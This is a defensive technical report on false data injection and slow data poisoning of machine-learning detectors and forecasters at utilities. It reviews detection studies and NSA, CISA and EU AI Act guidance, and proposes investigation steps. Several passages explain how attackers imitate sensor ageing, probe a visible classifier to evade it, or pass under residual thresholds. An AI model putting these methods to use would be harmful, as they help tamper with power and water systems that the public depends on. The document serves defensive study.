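*Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) describes attacks that make an estimator accept a false grid layout and others that hide a real outage. The second kind uses altered data from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record voltages and currents with precise time stamps. A line failure normally shifts these measurements, but an attacker can change them to hide the shift.

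Some methods also try to remove the false data. *A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) estimates the direction and size of an injected signal from changes in phasor measurements, then subtracts it. The study used data from the Central New York grid and a classifier designed to handle concept drift and missing labels. Subtraction is safe only if the change was injected, because removing a real change would put an outdated value back into the record.

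### Small errors that the grid rarely produces

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting false data small enough to pass for measurement noise. Some combinations of voltage angles in a grid barely affect the meters. An attacker who uses them can cause a large error in the estimated state with small changes to the readings.

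Li and colleagues apply singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to a recent series of measurements to find the directions in which the readings normally vary. They then monitor movement in all the other directions, where unmanipulated readings show little but noise. This approach does not assume that the operator has an accurate H. Before the analysis, they divide each complete set of simultaneous readings by its overall size. Many programs instead rescale each meter's readings separately, which distorts the relations that physical laws impose on the readings.

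On test grids with 14 to 118 buses, the researchers report better detection than with four other methods, including an autoencoder and an isolation forest. They gave the attacker a large archive of normal measurements and the ability to change any reading, so the test was demanding in that respect.

However, the method has to learn the normal directions from past data. If the false data had grown slowly throughout that period, the method would probably treat some of the change as normal. Li and colleagues also warn that AI-based dispatch can make H drift by changing how a grid operates, which helps small attacks pass as legitimate fluctuations.

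### A second model that the attacker can't query

In general research on data streams, adversarial concept drift means a change that somebody causes on purpose to defeat a model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that such drift depends on the model under attack, because the attacker first studies how that model responds. They therefore trained two classifiers on different input variables and let users and attackers see the output of only one. An attacker can learn to evade that classifier but gets no information about which other variables matter.

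The warning signal is disagreement between the two. After each new case, the program updates an average:

PD_t = λ · PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) · D_t

D_t is 1 if the classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree. With λ = 0.998, each new case has a weight of 1/500 in the average. The program flags possible drift when the average is more than three standard deviations from its normal value. If the classifiers normally disagree on 2 percent of cases, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the limit is 5 percent. A jump in disagreement to 20 percent would then trigger the warning after about 90 cases.

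An expert then correctly labels a batch of new cases. If the visible classifier's accuracy has dropped significantly, the program confirms the drift and retrains both classifiers on that batch.

The simulated attacker submitted inputs to the visible classifier, observed which ones it accepted, and built attack cases from the most promising. This attack evades a finished model, although retraining follows. Each test stream had 20,000 cases. Probing began at case 1,000 and the attack at case 10,000. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The "uncertain cases" method monitors for an increase in cases a classifier is unsure about.

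| Data | No retraining | Uncertain cases | Hidden classifier | All true labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2 | 74.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements by people and bots | 74.3 | 73.9 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Honest and fraudulent websites | 68.9 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

The hidden-classifier results are for a version that divides the variables again after each attack. It was nearly as accurate as a system given every true label, but needed labels for only 2.5 percent of the cases. Monitoring uncertain cases detected nothing, because the attacker had discarded inputs that a classifier might classify with low confidence.

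In longer streams with five attacks, this version signalled drift five times on each dataset, while a version that kept the original division of variables signalled it five to seven times. But keeping the original division has an advantage, because new divisions expose previously hidden variables to an attacker who stays for several rounds.

Legitimate cases never drifted in these tests, so the tests did not show that disagreement distinguishes malicious drift from legitimate drift. A genuine change that affected only some of the variables would also make the classifiers disagree. If it lowered accuracy, checking against the correct labels would confirm it as drift, just as it does for an attack. The method worked because it used hidden variables and the expert's labels, which the attacker couldn't influence. A plant could get the same advantage from a sensor that an intruder can't reach.

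### A detector trained to ignore a minority

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied false data that make a model retrain when it shouldn't, or keep it from following a real change. They object that detectors such as ADWIN measure only how much a stream has changed. Their own detector relies on the assumption that valid drift will become more and more common as the stream continues, whereas hostile data may come and go and usually make up a small share.

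The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that reconstructs its input. It averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 cases and fits a trend to those averages. A statistical test then checks whether the earlier trend helps predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. During training, one mechanism limits the influence of unusual cases, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted.

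Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams with between 1 million and 9.6 million cases, including records of network intrusions and sensor readings. They simulated poisoning in two ways. In one, they mislabeled 5 to 25 percent of the cases, chosen at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial cases, each group forming a consistent false pattern.

They judged each detector by the accuracy of a decision tree that used its signals to decide when to adapt. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams with both types of poison. With five established detectors, accuracy fell towards chance as the poison increased, and false patterns did more damage than random wrong labels. The published robustness score is hard to interpret beyond this ranking, because its formula defines a loss of accuracy but higher values count as better in the tables.

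Accuracy after adaptation is also an indirect measure, so a utility can't learn from it how often the detector mistook hostile drift for valid drift, or the reverse. Even 100 false groups add only 25,000 cases, 2.5 percent of the shortest stream, so the experiment fits the assumption that hostile data are a small minority. A slowly falsified meter breaks that assumption, because every reading from it is false and the false trend never stops. A steady drift might also make each trend easier to predict from the previous one. Valid changes can start as a small minority too, as when the first household customers install heat pumps.

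### Why the data stream may not be enough

A simple argument limits every test of this type, whatever its design. It has two premises:

1. The test uses only the data stream.
2. The attacker can make the stream look exactly as it would after some plausible innocent change.

A test is as likely to raise an alarm on an innocent change as on an attack that imitates it exactly, because both produce each possible data stream with the same probability and the test's answer depends only on the stream. If a utility adjusts its test so that only 1 percent of ageing sensors trigger an alarm, it will detect 1 percent of the attacks that exactly imitate ageing sensors.

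An imperfect imitation gives the defender a little more:

P(alarm | attack) ≤ P(alarm | innocent change) + ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the probability of any set of possible streams under the attack and its probability under the innocent change. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and ε = 0.1, the test detects at most 11 percent of these attacks. A better neural network can come closer to this limit but can't exceed it.

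The false alarms at issue here come from one innocent change, sensor ageing, rather than from ordinary days. A utility with 1,000 sensors, 20 of which age noticeably each year, could set an alarm for every sensor that drifts. If an attack imitated ageing in one sensor, the alarm would flag it along with the 20 worn ones, without showing which was which. The odds would still be 20 to 1 in favour of wear, so staff would naturally assume wear. Sanandaji, Poolla and Bitar (2014), in *An Abrupt Change Detection Heuristic with Applications to Cyber Data Attacks*, observe that engineers have traditionally blamed such changes on ageing meters, breakdowns or storms.

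The premise about exact imitation is the most open to doubt. It holds for the water tank with a single level sensor. It also has some support in grids. According to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026), an attacker may generate measurements that resemble a real fault. The premise is much harder to satisfy when the attacker can't reach every sensor, or needs a change larger than wear usually causes.

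### Sensors that the attacker can't reach

In the three-line example, the operator could add meters to measure consumption in towns B and C, making five meters for two unknowns. An intruder would then have to falsify at least four of the five readings to introduce a false state without changing the residual. Protecting any two meters therefore rules out every attack of the form a = Hc, even if the intruder controls the other three.

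Liu and colleagues prove that in a grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such an attack. With fewer meters, whether an attack exists depends on which ones the attacker controls. To rule out all of these attacks, the operator must protect enough meters to determine the grid's state from those meters alone, which requires at least as many protected meters as unknowns. For the 300-bus grid, that means around 300 of the 1,122 meters. This would be expensive, but a utility could start with the meters that protect its most important lines.

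Even with protection, an intruder can introduce errors small enough to pass the residual test as noise. In the version with three meters, suppose the operator allows a total residual of 5 megawatts. An intruder who controls one meter can then add up to 8.7 megawatts to an otherwise exact reading without setting off an alarm. Spreading the change over a year does not raise this limit, because the relation between the three flows stays fixed as long as the lines don't change. But if a program regularly recalibrated the meters against one another, the intruder could slowly shift the readings past the limit.

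A protected sensor also has to be independent of the suspect one. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe an experiment in which researchers sent false GPS signals to a PMU's clock. An error of microseconds was enough to push the PMU's readings beyond the permitted limits, without any change to the unit itself. Two units with separate wiring could still fail together if the same false signal reached both. Likewise, two level gauges offer little protection if their readings pass through the same compromised controller.

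At the Singapore water plant, related sensors blocked poisoning in the 2020 tests but not in the 2021 tests, which suggests that extra sensors can help but don't guarantee protection.

### Physical balances and their limits

Energy and water are conserved, so a meter can check whether reported flows balance without any model of past behaviour. In the false state from the three-line example, 280 megawatts leave the power station, but its output meter still reads 250. To hide the mismatch, the intruder would have to falsify that meter as well, and perhaps the station's fuel records.

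Balances are less effective at detecting a small drift when the flow is large. Suppose 10,000 cubic metres of water pass each week through a reservoir with a surface of 500 square metres. If the flow meters have a combined error of 0.5 percent, the calculated volume can be wrong by 50 cubic metres after a week. That is 10 centimetres of water, ten times the weekly drift of a level sensor that gains 1 centimetre a week. If the flow error always has the same sign, the error in the calculated volume also grows every week.

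Reading a marked staff in the water to the nearest centimetre would reveal the drift within a few weeks. This direct measurement is far more useful here than the balance, although it provides much less data.

### A change large enough to do harm

The intruder at the water tank needed the sensor to read 26 centimetres too high, whereas wear does not push readings toward a chosen error. Suppose calibration records show that untampered sensors drift in either direction, and that their errors after six months follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Only 0.5 percent would drift by 26 centimetres or more in the intruder's direction. An alarm set at 26 centimetres in that direction would detect the completed attack and produce about five false alarms among 1,000 untampered sensors.

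If a 10-centimetre error were enough to cause harm, the same approach would produce about 160 false alarms. The attacker's need to reach a target therefore helps detection most when harmless drift is small compared with harmful drift. Engineers can estimate in advance how much drift would cause harm, for example from the height between the normal water level and the overflow, and choose sensors that normally drift much less than that.

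Some attacks need only small changes. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe an attack on electricity markets that repeats small changes to price signals, causing economic losses and poor power quality. Li and colleagues study small changes that can produce large errors in the estimated state. A limit based on ordinary sensor wear would be too loose to detect these attacks.

### From a false reading to its cause

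An independent sensor can show that a reading is wrong, but a worn instrument and an intruder can both make it wrong. A technician can separate them more reliably by comparing the instrument with the record. For the water-level sensor, the checks would give these results:

| Check | Water level really changed | Worn sensor | Data altered after leaving the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an independent measurement match the archive? | Yes | No | No |
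| Does the sensor read a known level correctly? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the sensor's own display match the archive? | Yes | Yes | No |

If the sensor reads correctly but the archived values are 26 centimetres too high, wear is not the cause. The cause could still be an innocent software error, such as a wrong conversion factor, so the utility would need records of who changed the program and when. Tampering with the sensor itself would also produce the results in the "worn sensor" column. Intact seals, access records and a maintenance history showing how similar sensors have aged could help distinguish tampering from wear.

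*False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (2023) listed separating cyberattacks from physical causes as an open problem, and recommended combining measurements with network data and information about the grid's layout. The 2026 work on internet-connected grids addresses part of this problem by training classifiers on the MSU/ORNL dataset to label events as attacks or natural disturbances. Such a classifier relies on differences in its examples, so it can't separate an attack from a disturbance that produces identical data.

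Li and colleagues use only the grid's own measurements. The log-search tool that Shi and colleagues tested in 2026 comes closer to using outside evidence, because equipment logs can record an intrusion that does not show in the measurements. However, the tool missed half of the few cases of manipulated measurements in its test. In neither experiment did researchers falsify one sensor's readings gradually over months while a protected sensor recorded the true value. A utility could run that test cheaply with a spare gauge and a copy of its detector, adding the false drift only to the copy's data.

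## Official guidance to operators and its rule for telling drift from attack

The experiments on separating real change from manipulation relied on hidden variables, protected sensors or expert labels. Official guidance gives operators a much simpler test, the speed of the change. The US National Security Agency published this guidance in *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies write that a slow, gradual change is more likely to be data drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to come from an attacker. They use "data drift" broadly, to include concept drift.

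The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and by a large amount. They cite none of the sheet's 34 references for this rule.

### Testing the rule

The first half of the rule is probably true as a claim about likelihood. Sensors age and customers buy heat pumps all the time, while attacks on a utility's training data must be rare by comparison. If one slow change in 1,000 were hostile, an operator who called every slow change drift would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would miss every slow attack.

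The second half is more doubtful. The next table adds 100 abrupt changes, again with invented figures.

| Speed of change | Innocent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 999 | 1 |
| Abrupt | 95 | 5 |

An abrupt change here is 50 times as likely to be an attack as a slow one, so speed is useful evidence, but 19 out of 20 abrupt changes are still not attacks. An operator who follows the rule catches five of the six attacks but raises 95 false alarms, and so classifies about 91 percent of all changes correctly, compared with about 99 percent for an operator who assumes that no change is an attack.

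Abrupt changes with innocent causes are common on a grid. The 2020 lockdowns changed demand within days, and a failed power line changes power flows immediately. NSA and its partners' own list of causes of drift includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would abruptly raise every distance in the feed by 61 percent.

The sheet is also public, which gives attackers a reason to work slowly. If the five fast attackers in the table slowed down, six of the 1,005 slow changes would be attacks. Drift would still be the right guess for 99.4 percent of the slow changes, but the rule would catch no attacks and still raise 95 false alarms.

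Some attackers will act quickly. At the Singapore water plant, a single poisoning sample was enough for most of the simulated attacks on detectors with short sequences, and a rule that flags sudden changes might help in such cases. That rule would not help against an intruder who rewrites six months of the plant's archive in one evening, because the intruder can make the changes in the altered data look gradual. A backdoor may also cause no visible change until its trigger appears.

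Whether slow changes are worth investigating depends on the cost of a check and the cost of a missed attack. If a technician's visit costs $500, visiting all 1,000 sites costs $500,000 and finds one attack. That is worth doing only if the attack would cause more than $500,000 of damage, or if the worn sensors the technician finds are worth repairing. Checking every site from a desk at $20 each would cost $20,000. A utility could therefore run cheap checks on every slow change and send technicians only where the total shift is large enough to do harm. Staff would then use the speed of a change to decide how urgently to respond, but not to infer its cause.

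### Hashes, signatures and a true record of false readings

NSA and its partners give more useful advice on data provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. They recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that a program calculates from the data. If somebody changes one stored reading from 42 to 40, the code no longer matches. They also recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision digitally, and that a ledger of changes let people add entries but not remove them.

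Before each training run, the program should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise the owner to abort the run and audit the whole database. This would stop an intruder who rewrites the archive in an evening, unless the intruder could also produce valid signatures. It would also leave a record of honest corrections, such as de Vilmarest and Goude's correction to a single day's load during the forecasting competition.

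However, a hash protects a reading only once a program has calculated the hash, and a signature proves only who sent the reading. If an intruder spoofs the level sensor itself, the system will sign and store the false water level, and every later check will confirm that the archive is intact.

The agencies also recommend removing statistically unusual data before training. This filter suits cruder attacks, because slow poisoning is designed to look normal. They advise outnumbering false examples with genuine ones, but say this works only when the false examples are few, so it can't help with a single meter whose readings are all false.

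### What CISA asks of plants

In their December 2025 principles for operational technology, CISA and its partners refer readers to the NSA sheet, but their own advice depends less on speed. They first ask owners to list every AI component and log its inputs and outputs, with timestamps and an identity that distinguishes the AI from human users. They intend the logs for audits and forensic work, but the logs could also serve as a second copy of the data. If the log has a reading of 42 and the archive now has 40, somebody or something has changed the archive. This check works only if the intruder can't also edit the log.

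Owners should also maintain a known good state, so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. Slow poisoning makes it hard to tell which state is good. In the water-tank example, where the error grows by a centimetre a week, a four-week-old backup removes only 4 of the 26 centimetres. If intruders stayed for 300 days, as they did in Massachusetts, a utility that keeps 90 days of backups might have no clean one left. Most of the models described so far are small files, so keeping old versions for several years would cost little.

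CISA's next safeguard is a set of safe operating bounds for equipment, which should reveal drift as well as security problems. A fixed bound is especially useful because retraining can't move it. But a bound on the sensor's reading doesn't protect the tank if the reading stays within the bound while the actual water level exceeds it. A separate float switch at the overflow level would protect the tank in that case.

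CISA and its partners add that safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. A setpoint is a fixed value entered by an engineer, while an anomaly detector usually learns its limits from data. The change may catch subtler faults, but it replaces a limit that poisoned data can't alter with one that it can. An operator could add the detector and keep the setpoint as a backup.

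Where AI acts directly on the controls, the agencies want points at which a person has to intervene, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also warn that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to run a plant by hand. For retraining, an engineer might have to approve each new model. In the tank example, that engineer would approve 26 reasonable changes of 1 centimetre each. The approval screen would therefore have to show the total change since a fixed date as well as the change since last week.

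### When to go back to a system without AI

CISA also advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when a model's output falls below a required standard of performance or safety. This protects a plant from a model that has obviously failed, but the drifting electricity meter described earlier is harder to catch. Suppose the utility stops using its forecasting model when the error passes 3 percent. With a true load of 1,000 megawatts and a meter that gains 1 megawatt a week, the real error passes 3 percent in week 35. The recorded error stays under half a percent, so the utility never switches.

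Switching to a non-AI fallback might not help much. A simple rule that copies last week's load would use the same meter and end up slightly further from the true load than the model. A better trigger for switching would be something that doesn't depend on the meter, such as how often operators have to use their reserve power stations.

CISA and its partners advise operators to keep updating models and to test them in simulated environments before deployment. The testing is a safeguard if engineers build the simulator from the physics of the plant. If they tune it to the same archive that trained the model, both will contain any error in that archive, and the model will pass the test.

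CISA advises operators to keep a known good state and also to keep updating. They can do both by retraining one model and keeping another frozen, as described earlier, though the guidance doesn't spell this out. NSA also allows owners to delete old data that are no longer relevant, but a utility that deleted too much would lose its means of comparison.

### An order for investigating a suspected shift

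The two documents contain most of the steps for an investigation, but not as one procedure. The order below and everything in the last column are inferences.

| Step | Stated in the guidance | Inferred here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data's provenance | NSA: verify hashes, signatures and the record of changes; stop training if the database check fails | Pause retraining on suspicion alone, and copy the logs |
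| 2. Compare with archived models | CISA: maintain a known good state | Run several old versions on today's data to date the shift |
| 3. Take independent measurements | CISA: use alternative sensors to check AI output | Use the result to decide whether the change is real |
| 4. Roll back | CISA: restore from a backup | Choose a version from before the shift, and exclude the disputed data too |
| 5. Retrain under control | CISA: update models and test them before deployment; NSA: clean the data before every training run | Compare versions trained with and without the disputed data |

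If people or equipment are in danger, the operator should switch to a safe fallback before investigating. Otherwise it makes sense to begin with provenance, because staff can check it from a desk and old logs may soon be overwritten.

The second step can show when a shift began. Suppose the tank's sensor was accurate until week 8 and has gained 1 centimetre a week since, so that in week 20 it is 12 centimetres wrong. The operator runs five archived detectors on the current readings:

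| Detector trained in | Residual in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Week 4 | 12 cm |
| Week 8 | 12 cm |
| Week 12 | 8 cm |
| Week 16 | 4 cm |
| Week 19 | 1 cm |

The first two detectors agree, and each later one treats more of the shift as normal. The change therefore began between weeks 8 and 12, and the week 8 detector is the last of the five from before it. An operator who had kept only the most recently retrained detector would have seen only the last row.

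These residuals would look the same if a new pump had really changed how the tank fills, so operators should take an independent measurement before rolling back the retrained model. CISA suggests checking AI output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or human senses. A dipstick is enough for a tank. If the dipstick agrees with the sensor, the change is real and the retrained model should stay in service.

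Rolling back a model after a real change does harm. In the first month of the French lockdown, switching from the best single adaptive model back to the standard one would have raised the average forecast error from 2.73 to 4.83 percent.

If the dipstick and sensor readings differ, the operator can restore the week 8 detector, which will correctly raise alarms until somebody repairs the sensor. The operator also has to keep readings from after week 8 out of the next training run, or the program will learn the error again. Subtracting 12 centimetres from those readings would not correct them, because the error grew over time and the operator measured it with the dipstick only once. The checks on the sensor and its stored data described in the previous section can help establish whether wear, a software fault or a person caused the error.

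As a last step, the utility can train one model with the disputed data and another without them. If the two load forecasts differ by less than, say, the reserve, operators can use the more cautious one while the investigation continues. If they differ by more, an engineer should look at the independent measurements before deciding which to use, because testing both models against the disputed meter would favour the poisoned one.

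### Which duties are binding

The actions in CISA's December document are voluntary. In North America, the binding security rules for the bulk power system are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the grid reliability body NERC writes and the US energy regulator FERC approves. According to a commentary in Energy Central, NERC drafted almost all of these standards before generative AI became important, and they don't mention AI. A model on a computer that the standards cover would presumably still have to meet the rules for that computer.

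FERC's approval of modified CIP standards took effect in May 2026, but the changes are meant to let utilities securely use virtualization (running several separate systems on one machine) and other new technologies. The CIP categories for medium- and high-impact systems also leave out most of the technology behind generation, transmission and balancing, according to a January 2026 roadmap attributed to NERC (2026).

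Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It requires them to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and their providers must address data poisoning, among other attacks, where appropriate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for critical infrastructure and the other stand-alone uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

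Many of the models that utilities retrain will probably never fall under Article 15. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that a system must meet to count as high-risk. Its provider must intend it as a safety component, its use must concern the operation of infrastructure such as electricity or water supply, and its operator must be a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate directive. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

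The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists the Commission's examples:

| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | High-risk |
| Forecasting energy demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |
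| Warning a control centre of a possible outage | Not high-risk |
| Finding anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Monitoring grid networks only for cyberattacks | Not high-risk |

The first and sixth examples are hard to tell apart, since a person checks the anomaly in one and uses it to make a decision in the other. The fourth is odd because the AI Act Service Desk accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but excludes it on the grounds that the link to harm is indirect. A poisoned load forecast also does its damage indirectly, by affecting which power stations operators start or leave off.

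The law's wording is less clear. The European Union now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The second part could in principle cover a forecasting system, although the regulation's introductory text excludes systems that only optimize performance. The guidelines were still a draft in the summer of 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. General cybersecurity law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, still applies to electricity companies even when their systems fall outside the high-risk class.

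McCann FitzGerald notes that a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 has to comply only after a significant change to its design, although public authorities have to bring theirs into line by August 2030. The European Union's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention scheduled retraining. Refitting a model on new data probably leaves its design unchanged, in which case a utility could retrain an old detector for years before Article 15 applied to it.

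### The record of real attacks

Neither guidance document names a case of a poisoned model at a working utility or plant. The most concrete figures in the NSA sheet concern text and images from the web. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and a person who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. For some datasets, control of enough addresses for an effective attack would cost as little as $60. The agencies also cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia by editing it just before its regular snapshots. Both figures come from 2023 research on what attackers could do.

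A confirmed case of poisoning would need evidence that the training data were false, that someone falsified them deliberately, and that a model in service changed as a result. The intrusion at the Massachusetts utility meets none of these conditions. The poisoning results at the Singapore plant and in the load-forecasting studies come from researchers' experiments.

The lack of a named case in the guidance is weak evidence that none has happened. A utility without archived models or independent readings could hardly confirm one, and staff who follow the speed rule would record a slow attack as drift. CISA encourages companies to share information about AI security incidents, but sharing is voluntary, so a utility that did find a poisoned model might not tell anyone outside the company.
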